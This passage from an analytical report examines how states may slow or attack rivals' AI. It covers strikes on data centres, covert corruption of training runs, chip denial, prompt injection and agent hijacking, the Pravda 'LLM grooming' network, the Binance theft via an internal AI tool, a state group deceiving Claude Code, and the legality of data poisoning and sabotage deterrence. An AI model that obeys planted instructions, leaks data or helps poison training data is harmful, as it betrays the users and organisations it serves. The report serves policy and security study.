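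The choice of targets leaves Ukraine's aim unclear. A country trying to cripple Russian AI would begin with Yandex and Sberbank, but so would one trying to disrupt daily life, because the two companies run much of what Russians do online. VKontakte fits the second aim better, as do the refineries and retailers' warehouses that Ukraine had been bombing. The strikes are good evidence that a state can take AI training machines out of use, but unless Kyiv releases more of its reasoning, they are weak evidence that Ukraine intended to do so.

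The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set Russia back further but to have minimal effect on the global AI race. Sberbank estimates that Russian models trail the American and Chinese leaders by up to nine months, while a university close to the Kremlin has put Russia's lag at three to five years.

### Comparing the damage

The delay from a strike depends on what other computing the victim owns. Suppose a developer loses half its computing for six months. If it cuts back all its projects equally, it loses three months of work. If it moves its most important training run to the surviving machines and postpones everything else, that run may hardly be delayed. If every machine suitable for training was in the half it lost, it loses the full six months of training. Yandex may be close to this last case, since its three supercomputers all went out of use within four days.

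The damage from covertly corrupting a training run can range from nothing to the loss of the whole run. If the corruption begins on day 10 of a 90-day run and the developer discovers it on day 90, the developer has to return to the last good copy and repeat 80 days of training. It also has to work out which copy that is, and may start to doubt models it finished earlier. Catching the corruption in a spot check on day 12 would reduce the loss to about two days. The attacker may never learn how much time the developer lost. That would be a serious drawback for a government that needs to delay a rival by six months, whereas it could use satellite images to confirm that a building had burned.

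Covert sabotage is much easier to deny than a drone strike. No government has publicly admitted to fast16 after more than twenty years, whereas neither Moscow nor Kyiv tried to disown its drone strikes in these wars. A state at peace with its rival has far more reason to hide its part, because it risks retaliation. Because covert sabotage is secret, countries that believe it happens can suspect it wherever a project goes wrong, as China suspected Nvidia's chips without publishing any proof.

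Open destruction has clearly hurt more bystanders than covert sabotage. The strikes on cities with data centres killed people, and the outages spread to countries that had no part in the war. fast16's makers designed it to stay inside the victim's network and not to affect ordinary engineering work. Stuxnet spread to tens of thousands of computers around the world, although it did no comparable physical damage outside its target.

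The effects of sabotage would probably be harder to contain with an AI model than with a bomb simulation. Only weapons designers saw the wrong numbers from fast16, but hospitals, schools and programmers all use general-purpose models. If covert sabotage made a model less reliable and the developer released it without noticing, its errors would reach the public.

### Sabotage and lawful denial

A state can also slow a rival's AI development by restricting its access to chips, without interfering with anything the rival owns. The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes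 the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

The effect could exceed anything confirmed at Yandex. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas access to Nvidia chips. A licence requirement may not cut off all access, so the delay may be shorter.

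Sabotage and denial can therefore cause similar delays. In denial, a state withholds goods or services that it has the power to regulate, under a published rule that companies can plan around. In sabotage, it interferes with equipment or work that the rival already has. "Lawful" here means lawful in the country that makes the rule. Other countries may still challenge the rule under international trade law, as China did when it took an earlier set of US chip controls to the World Trade Organization in December 2022.

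Whether a remote shutdown switch counts as sabotage would depend on whether customers knew about it and how it was used. If the law required one and Nvidia told its customers, a Chinese company could refuse to buy the chip, and the switch would be a harsh condition of sale. A secret switch would become a tool of sabotage as soon as someone used it to stop a customer's work. US agencies recommend giving altered answers to suspected copiers, which is closer to sabotage than the chip rule is because the copier doesn't know it is getting worse material.

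Denying a country chips can also make the effects of sabotage last longer. Yandex's supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, a model launched in 2020. Sanctions make even those hard for Russia to replace, while an American company that lost the same machines in a fire could order newer ones. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September that difficulty buying modern chips was the main reason Russia trailed the US and China in AI. The Russian internet activist Mikhail Klimarev told Reuters that such equipment still reaches the country, but that it is expensive, comes by indirect routes, and requires finding a seller who isn't afraid of sanctions.

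## Manipulation of models and agents in use

A state that can't reach a rival's weights, training data or chips can often still supply text that the rival's model will read. This manipulation leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer who compared them with a clean copy would find no difference.

Planted text can contain instructions, as in prompt injection, or false information, and the two need different defences. A developer can train a model to ignore commands in web pages, but a model that answers questions by searching the web has to rely on some of what it finds there.

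Manipulation is usually less durable than a backdoor, although some agents keep notes between sessions and may save the planted text in them. The effects of an agent's actions can also outlast the manipulation. If an agent has already sent a file to a stranger, behaving correctly in later sessions does little to limit the harm.

### Why an agent obeys the wrong text

The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any page the agent has fetched reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give a fetched page less authority than the user. But models learn this ranking from examples, so they follow it most of the time rather than always, and nothing in the computer enforces it.

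Databases once had a similar problem, because they could treat text that a visitor typed into a web form as a command. Engineers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. Nobody has found an equally clean solution for language models, partly because users often want a model to act on what it reads. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program according to its manual wants it to follow instructions that a stranger wrote.

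The South Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, gives the example of an assistant that, while summarising a supplier's document, takes a hidden sentence as an order to send out the customer list. The damage depends on what the company has allowed the assistant to do. An assistant that can only write summaries will at worst produce a bad one, but if it can also search company files, send email and operate the payment system, one mistake can lose the company data or money. Because the assistant acts through a company-issued account, a check on who has logged in will not detect anything wrong.

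이 recommends separating permission to read from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. He doesn't think it is enough to tell the model to ignore outside instructions, since that is only more text for it to read. The programmer Simon Willison similarly warned in 2025 against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents most data theft but also makes the agent much less useful, so companies keep granting all three.

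In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft's office assistant leak internal data, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. An attack like this would let an intelligence service steal data by sending an email, which is easier than breaking into a network. Armed forces that put models into their planning software expose themselves to the same weakness. Even so, no public case appears to show a government hijacking another country's agent with planted text.

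### The Pravda network

Pravda, a network of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, is the best-known suspected state-linked attempt to influence chatbots. It involves false information and no hidden commands. The French government agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. That ties the network to Russian interests but doesn't establish that the Russian government directs it.

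By early 2025 the network had about 150 sites in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the sites published 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them, and the main English-language site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. The group suggested that the articles were meant for AI systems, a practice it called "LLM grooming". Low readership is consistent with that theory, but also with a contractor being paid by the article or an attempt to raise search rankings.

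NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit in March 2025 that tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a user who wanted help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of the 450 answers.

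That figure is little evidence of what an ordinary user would see. If the chatbots had repeated a claim every time a user asked for propaganda, and never otherwise, the result would also have been 33%. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request may have poor safeguards, but Pravda would not be the cause of them.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025), published in a Harvard journal, tested four popular chatbots and found much lower rates of disinformation than NewsGuard's audit. About 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The references appeared mostly in answers on obscure subjects that reliable news sites had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots drew on these sites because better sources were scarce, and that this was no evidence of successful grooming. They also criticised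 NewsGuard for keeping its prompts private, which prevents anyone else from repeating the audit.

A third test, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in London, supports the view that results depend heavily on the kind of question asked. In October 2025 the institute reported that four chatbots had cited Russian state-linked sources in 18% of answers about the war in Ukraine. The rate was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for malicious ones. This test measures something broader than the other two studies, because a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it.

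The 5% figure is probably more accurate than the 33% figure for someone who asks a neutral question. Even 5% is too high for chatbot use in general, because the researchers asked about subjects where they expected trouble. A 5% rate would still be worthwhile for a network that costs little to run. All three studies tested chatbots that their makers have since replaced.

### Training data or live search?

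A Pravda article could reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. The developer could have collected it for training, which would be data poisoning, or the chatbot could have found it through a web search while answering. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for an Israeli security institute, lists Pravda under real-world cases of data poisoning. But Hershkovitz's summary doesn't support that heading, because it describes only a risk that the material could later enter training data or come up through search.

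The public evidence suggests that Pravda articles reach chatbots' answers through search more than through training. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda articles, and a chatbot that supplies a working link to a recent article has usually looked it up. The pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found is also consistent with search, because if only one site covers a rumour, a search for the rumour will return that site, however little influence it had on training. Developers could also have trained on the Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl, but the pages' presence there doesn't show that any model learned from them.

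Researchers could often tell whether a false claim came from search or from training by asking a model the same question with its search tool on and then off. If the claim disappears when the tool is off, it came from search. If it remains, the model learned it in training, though perhaps not from the Pravda network, which copies stories that RT and Telegram channels have already published. Publication dates also help, because a model can't have learned a story that first appeared after its training data ended.

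To prove that Pravda itself changed a model, someone would have to train the model once with the network's pages and once without them, then compare the answers. This is practical for small models with public training data, and the experiments on poisoned training text partly show how to do it. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a frontier model.

If models pick up the network's claims through search, companies can immediately drop its sites from their results. If the claims come from training data, companies have to filter the next model's data and perhaps retrain the current one. Neither measure would remove all the claims, because people repeat them elsewhere. Hershkovitz notes that the network's material has got into several language editions of Wikipedia, which few developers would want to block.

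### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI said that North Korea "was responsible for the theft" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). It blamed TraderTraitor, its name for a hacking campaign that raises money for the North Korean government, and published a list of addresses holding the stolen funds (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies responsibility.

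Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued within hours, mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop and found no evidence that the keys to the wallets had leaked. The fuller report of 3 November added that the attackers had used one of the exchange's own AI tools. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a Reuters story, gives this sequence:

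| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | A developer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. |
| September | A second engineer, who was looking for a job, downloaded malicious code after interviews with a company that didn't exist. |
| 20 October | The attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. |
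| 29 October | They used stolen credentials to drain five wallets of one currency in four minutes, then took others for nearly four hours. |

Binance got about $2.85 billion of the money frozen or intercepted, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Some of the coverage exaggerates AI's role. In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames the practice of having AI write software from plain-language requests. But by his own account, the developer was looking for an AI coding tool in June and ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. Binance caught that infection, but the attackers kept what they had learned about the team.

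Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, draws a more careful conclusion in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argues that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. The rest was familiar, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal's company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he had more to gain commercially from emphasizing the fake interview.

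Segal is probably right about the other steps. The FBI blamed the same campaign for the theft of about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and nobody reported that the victim's AI had helped. But the AI tool was involved at an important point, when the attackers moved from an engineer who apparently couldn't reach the wallets to developers who could. How much it mattered depends on whose permissions it had. If it could do only what the second engineer could, the attackers might have managed the same thing by hand, perhaps more slowly. If it could reach colleagues' computers that he couldn't, it gave the attackers new access, and Binance would have been much safer without it.

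Reuters doesn't report that anyone tricked the model, but its account doesn't rule it out. The attackers may have planted instructions for the model, or they may just have used it as the engineer would have, from his computer and in his name. In the second case, nobody manipulated the model, which did what an apparently authorised user asked. Either way, the hackers used the AI tool to get money, so this is a poor example of a state attacking another country's AI. It is more useful as a warning about what an intruder can do with an internal agent.

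### Testing how easily agents are hijacked

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured how often planted instructions take over an agent. CAISI is part of NIST, the US government's standards agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In its tests, an agent gets an ordinary job, such as handling a user's email in a simulated office. Some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out.

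The institute published its first results in January 2025, for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in the test collection succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the US and British institutes then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded against the same agent 81% of the time. A developer who had tested the agent only against known attacks would have thought it fairly safe.

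In another part of the study, repeated attempts also helped the attackers, raising average success from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The rate was lower because the agent reliably resisted some tasks and readily carried out others. An attacker therefore gains more from finding a task the agent will carry out than from repeating one it resists.

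CAISI compared Chinese and American models in September 2025. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the leading US models in the comparison. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' login details.

The ratio doesn't show how safe the better models were. Twelve times as likely could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and a bank would judge those risks very differently. CAISI is also part of a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, though not to dismiss the result. Nor does the result suggest that DeepSeek made its model weak on purpose. American developers may have put more effort into training their models to resist manipulation.

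More recent figures come from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with CAISI, its British counterpart and several developers. According to results published in March 2026, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and succeeded against all 13. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't comparable with the 81%, because contestants of varying skill tried many different ideas and also had to hide the result from the user.

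Even at the lowest success rate, 0.5%, an attacker succeeds about once in 200 attempts, and a government has the resources to make that many. It could also practise on its own copy of an open model, where no developer would see the failures.

Chinese companies and agencies that use Chinese models would suffer most from any weakness in them, which American intelligence services could exploit. The weakness would also be present in the United States, where Chinese open models are already widely used across the economy, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committee warns that the security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, and CAISI's experience with Claude suggests that the same warning should apply to American models. The DeepSeek comparison is more than a year old, and developers in both countries have since replaced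 the models it covered.

### Turning an agent and using one

Hijacking someone's AI agent and using AI to hack ordinary computers have different victims and call for different defences, though news reports often treat them as one subject. In a hijacking, the attacker uses the permissions of the victim's own agent against the victim. A hacker who writes malicious code with AI uses his own model, and the target may have no AI at all.

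In November 2025 Anthropic reported a case of the second kind. It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations worldwide and had got into a few of them. The hackers had deceived the model by telling it that it was helping a security company with defensive tests. They misused an American company's product as its users, without hijacking anyone else's agent, and most of the harm fell on organisations other than Anthropic.

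The distinction between using a model to attack and attacking the model itself also matters for reading test results. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures how well Moonshot's model can attack ordinary systems, partly through a benchmark that requires turning a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 was therefore less useful to a hacker than those models, but the score does not measure how easily a hacker could take over an agent built on it.

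Guesses about the Binance theft show how easily people confuse the two. Four days after the theft, before Binance published its findings, 이 wrote that the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools, because they had beaten one of the best-defended exchanges in the world. Binance's report later showed that the AI involved belonged to the exchange itself.

NSA, CISA and FBI say in their September advisory that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development and also used prompt injections to try to make the agent identify as a MiniMax product. The agencies don't say whether this worked or what it was for. One possible reason is that a model trained on Claude's answers can learn to call itself Claude, which is embarrassing in a product sold as original. If Claude called itself a MiniMax model instead, its answers would need less cleaning before being used for training.

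This manipulation affected only MiniMax's own Claude Code sessions. The agencies accuse the company, not the Chinese government. On that evidence, the company broke a supplier's rules, which is very different from a state turning a rival's agent against its owner.

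## What military doctrine and international law say

Governments have said little in public about attacking other countries' AI. Most of the bolder statements come from officers, lawyers and newspaper contributors who speak only for themselves, though news reports sometimes wrongly present these as policy. No treaty deals specifically with the subject. Shaza Arif, writing on The Forge, an Australian defence website, calls the absence of international regulations a major gap. General rules on spying, interference and war still apply, but governments disagree about several of them.

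### Official statements

In March 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced SABER, a 24-month programme to build a red team for battlefield AI. A red team plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that soldiers deserve to know their AI is secure. DARPA admits on its programme page, *SABER*, that nobody has demonstrated attacks on AI "in operational settings" and that the risks "remain largely unknown". The red team will test ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

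In February 2026 BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract for part of DARPA's SABER programme, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The word "defend" is slightly misleading, because DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the programme "is not interested in defense". The red team will share what it finds, but others are responsible for making the tested systems more robust. DARPA also told bidders that means of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones were "certainly within scope".

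The US could therefore use some of SABER's tools against other countries' weapons. That is weak evidence that it plans to attack foreign AI companies, especially as DARPA excluded language models from the programme. The clearest official American support for tampering with foreign training is still the September 2026 advice to give suspected copiers altered answers, which isn't military doctrine.

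The most senior Chinese official to comment recently is Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. His article appeared on 13 September 2026 in the internet regulator's journal. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, lists his six risks, including foreign propaganda made with AI, foreign spies using AI to collect Chinese data, and US technology controls. He also warns that hacking has entered a stage of AI against AI, citing Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs.

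Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China and did not discuss China's own hacking. He mentions data poisoning only in passing, as something that could amplify social prejudices, not as a foreign attack. He calls for a national system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The article is good evidence that Beijing worries about American AI, but not that it believes the US has poisoned Chinese models.

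His ministry had warned about polluted training data in August 2025. Science and Technology Daily (2025) covered the warning and cited research in which training data containing 0.01% false text raised a model's harmful output by 11.2%, and data containing 0.001% raised it by 7.2%. A specialist quoted in the story blamed both careless data collection and deliberate poisoning.

### Chinese military writing

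In 2020, a contributor to PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, wrote that breaking into and damaging a potential enemy's systems is normal in war, and that AI algorithms are still vulnerable to poisoned data. Another contributor predicted in 2021 that data deception would be used in peace as well as war, and would spread from people to machines. The contributor gave the Normandy landings as an example of deception, because the Allies had sent two reconnaissance planes to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy.

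By May 2025 the newspaper was recommending simultaneous attacks on an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power, according to Tye Graham and Peter Singer in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). Attacks on data include corrupting training examples and coating vehicles so that sensors mistake one for another. Attacks on computing power include physical and cyber strikes on data centres.

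Graham and Singer conclude that the PLA defines the enemy's AI as a set of targets and assigns work on attacking each one. That conclusion is somewhat strong for evidence drawn largely from newspaper articles and military studies. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, another PLA Daily article, explains that the newspaper's editors review its contents for alignment with military and party positions. But an article can be acceptable to the leadership without being an order. The exercises that Graham and Singer describe mostly involve decoys. In one, at Zhurihe, dummy guns fooled the opposing side's AI-assisted targeting, and that side lost more than half of its firing units when they gave away their positions.

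Chinese officers also worry about attacks on their own AI systems. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals. The articles mostly discussed using AI to find and strike targets faster, but some raised fears of backdoors and of attacks on computing centres or power plants. Wang and colleagues caution that the journals may not reflect what the PLA does in practice. The same caution applies to *淺談中共兵棋推演變革*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal that discusses interfering with Chinese military AI but is not a statement of Taiwanese policy.

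### An American proposal for covert poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, calls for the US to poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI during peacetime, so that their systems misread American forces in a future war. He makes the case in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a law centre at the West Point military academy. He argues that this would be lawful covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which covers secret efforts to influence conditions abroad. The president would have to approve the operation and notify Congress.

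This argument is mainly about who in Washington may approve the operation. The covert action statute doesn't let a president authorise breaches of the Constitution or US statutes, but it doesn't mention international law. Conti also relies on a Pentagon manual that, by his account, permits intelligence staff to access or exploit foreign military technology under proper authority. It isn't clear that this permission extends to corrupting a system.

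Conti doesn't think the wartime rules on sparing civilians bind planners in peacetime, but he recommends following them as a matter of policy. He accepts that a poisoned system could malfunction and cause destruction, and that the US might be blamed for civilian deaths. His article carries a disclaimer that the views are his own, but Inside Telecom's headline, *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon*, seems to present his proposal as an existing practice.

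### Spying, sovereignty and intervention

International law treats a theft or an attack as a state's act if the state's own officers carried it out, or if others did so on its instructions or under its direction or control. Giving hackers money or tools may be unlawful in itself, but it doesn't automatically make everything they do the state's act. Being aware of the activity isn't enough, and US agencies allege only that Beijing is aware of distillation.

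No general rule of international law forbids peacetime espionage, although most countries punish foreign spies under their own laws. Stealing model weights would therefore probably be a crime in the victim's country without necessarily breaching international law. In 2015 the US and China each promised that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to give their companies a commercial advantage. The promise isn't a treaty, and it doesn't cover theft for military purposes. Either government could easily claim a military purpose for stealing a frontier model.

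The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen extend this tolerance to sabotage. Their 2024 chapter "Attacking Big Data", which they summarise in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, asks whether the US could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They conclude that it could if it designed the operation carefully, because no rule makes espionage or cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. They say they aren't advocating such an operation.

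Corn and Jensen point to a long history of peacetime sabotage, but that history shows only that states do it, not that they accept it as lawful. The lack of a specific rule against sabotage is also weak evidence that it is lawful. No specific rule bans arson by governments, for example, but burning down another country's factory would break several general rules.

Sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, may be one of those general rules. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that sovereignty created no separate ban on cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. But France said in 2019 that breaking into French systems, or causing effects in France by digital means, may violate its sovereignty. In 2024 the African Union called any unauthorised access by a foreign state unlawful. The US has kept its position vague.

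Under the French view, a foreign service that altered weights on a server in Paris would probably break international law, and one that only copied them might too. The British view is that neither act would be unlawful unless it amounted to intervention or force. Corn has argued elsewhere that sovereignty is a background principle rather than a binding rule, and the claim that a careful operation would be lawful depends heavily on that argument. Poisoning the public web is a harder case because the attacker doesn't enter anyone's computer. The French wording about effects could cover it, but a rule that broad would also cover a lot of ordinary propaganda.

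The rule against intervention has wider support. It forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen argue that the attacker's intended result matters more than whether data is corrupted or who owns it. An operation may be coercive if it is meant to dictate China's actions or deprive China of something it has a right to control. Secretly making a commercial chatbot worse probably doesn't qualify. Britain said in 2022 that disrupting essential medical care or a country's economic stability could qualify, so corrupting a model that hospitals depend on would be legally much riskier.

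This is a legal problem for MAIM, the proposed system of deterrence by sabotage, because a state that publicly threatens to sabotage a project unless its rival stops has announced a coercive purpose. The state also couldn't easily present the sabotage as self-defence, because Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that developing AI amounts to an armed attack. They find that such development usually isn't unlawful intervention either, so there would usually be no unlawful act to justify countermeasures (normally illegal steps a state takes to make another stop breaking the law).

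### When tampering becomes a use of force

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except with the other state's consent, with Security Council authorisation, or in self-defence. Corn and Jensen say in their Lieber Institute summary that data poisoning is unlikely to count as force. That seems right at the moment of poisoning, when nobody has been hurt and nothing has broken, but governments usually look at an operation's effects. Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that a cyber operation would probably be force if it "proximately" resulted in death, injury or significant destruction. One of his examples was disabling air traffic control so that planes crash.

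Suppose a state corrupts the training data of a medical model, and hospitals in another country adopt the model two years later. The model advises on a million patients, and the tampering raises the number of fatal errors from 100 to 120. Nobody can say which 20 of the 120 deaths the tampering caused, so even a careful investigation might not connect any particular death to the attack.

The delay shouldn't excuse the attacker, just as it wouldn't excuse someone who buried a mine. A better defence is that other people made decisions in between. The developer tested the model, a regulator may have approved it, and doctors followed its advice. If the attacker chose a medical model because it wanted patients to get dangerous advice, it was counting on those decisions, and the operation should qualify as a use of force. If it wanted to slow down a general-purpose chatbot that a hospital later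 happened to adopt, the deaths were much harder to foresee, and many governments would probably hesitate to call the operation a use of force. The attacker's defence would be weaker if it learned about the hospital and kept quiet to protect the operation.

An attacker who corrupts a military model is tampering with a system built to kill. Conti's example is a drone that misidentifies American vehicles. The tampering may save lives if the drone holds its fire. If the drone hits a bus instead, the state that launched it should have checked the target, but the state that corrupted it may share responsibility. If a peacetime attack made an air-defence system shoot down an airliner, there would be a strong case for calling the attack a use of force. Corn and Jensen's conclusion therefore holds for operations that slow down AI research, but not for every kind of poisoning.

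A state that is the victim of unlawful force may still have no right to respond with force. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, which permit self-defence. The US maintains that any unlawful use of force can qualify. Governments also disagree about whether force requires physical harm. France has said it doesn't rule out treating an operation without physical effects as force, and the Netherlands has said it doesn't rule this out for an operation with very serious economic effects.

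Corn and Jensen note that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, although no state has formally said so. A victim of poisoned data would have less visible damage to point to than Iran had with its broken centrifuges.

### A data centre in wartime

During an armed conflict, the rules that Conti treats as policy guides become binding. Deceiving an enemy's sensors is generally a lawful ruse, so the PLA's dummy guns raise no legal problem. Disguising a tank as an ambulance in order to kill is perfidy, which the laws of war forbid. It is less clear how this ban applies if the tank looks like an ambulance only to the enemy's AI and a person would still recognize it as a tank.

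A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions allows an attack on an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The US has not joined the protocol but applies similar conditions, which it interprets more broadly to include some industries that sustain a war effort.

A data centre that trains AI models can be a military objective even if it also processes civilian card payments. Whether it is one depends largely on what the AI is for.

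| What the AI servers do | Military objective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run the army's drone-targeting model | Yes | They contribute directly to the fighting |
| Train an update that the army will install next week | Probably | The advantage is close and specific |
| Train a general-purpose model that the army might adopt | Doubtful | The advantage is speculative |
| Train a chatbot with no military use | No | Commercial or national prestige isn't military action |
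| Nothing yet, but the army has reserved them | Possibly | Intended use counts if the attacker has good evidence of it |

Even if the data centre qualifies, the attacker must call off the strike if it expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Deaths among the building's civilian staff and neighbours clearly count. A day without card payments is mostly an inconvenience, which doesn't count under the protocol, but somebody could die because a pharmacy can't sell medicine. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants commanders to consider such foreseeable indirect harm, while the Pentagon's law of war manual allows them to disregard remote harm. After the strikes on Yandex, whose users reported trouble with glucose monitors, a commander would find it harder to call such effects unforeseeable.

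Governments also disagree about whether the payment records are protected. Israel said in 2020 that only tangible things count as objects under these rules, so deleting data wouldn't by itself damage a civilian object. France says civilian data, including bank and medical records, is protected. The attacker must also take feasible precautions. If temporarily disabling the AI servers would achieve the same result as burning down the building, the attacker should disable the servers instead.

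Russia said that two of the data centres it struck in Kyiv supplied internet to Ukrainian forces. If true, that would support treating them as military objectives, but it wouldn't settle whether the civilian harm was excessive. It also wouldn't make the invasion lawful, because the rules on starting a war are separate from the rules on fighting one. Ukraine said it was responding in kind, which is a weaker justification for its individual strikes. The protocol binds both countries and forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukraine would need to show that the Yandex and Sberbank sites had a military use or purpose.

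### What governments haven't said

No government appears to have published a legal position specifically on poisoned training data or on stolen or altered model weights. China strongly asserts sovereignty over its part of cyberspace but has been reluctant to discuss how the laws of war apply there, arguing that doing so could legitimise cyberwar. By not taking a public position, a government can keep the option of using these methods and still object credibly when a rival uses them.

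The United States could probably defend its advice about suspected copiers, since giving them correct but less useful answers intrudes on no network and coerces nobody. It would have much more trouble defending a hidden trigger that later made a Chinese hospital's model dangerous.

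## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

A threat to sabotage another country's AI would be hard to defend in law, but a government that feared for its survival might make one anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such threats could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still retaliate and destroy it. Under MAIM, a government gives up on dominating the world through AI because it expects rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

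### The argument for MAIM

The paper, published in March 2025, is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if progress became only ten times as fast, a country would get through a decade of AI development in a year, and a six-month lead would be worth five years at the old pace.

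Their case for deterrence needs five premises, though they don't number them:

1. A rival's bid for AI dominance threatens a state's survival.
2. The state can see the bid coming.
3. It can sabotage the bid at a cost it can bear.
4. The rival believes this.
5. The rival trusts that restraint will spare it.

If only the first three conditions hold, the state may sabotage its rival but won't deter it. Without the fifth, the rival has little to gain by holding back.

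Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, so that a state can start low and give its rival time to back down. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by theft of model weights and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

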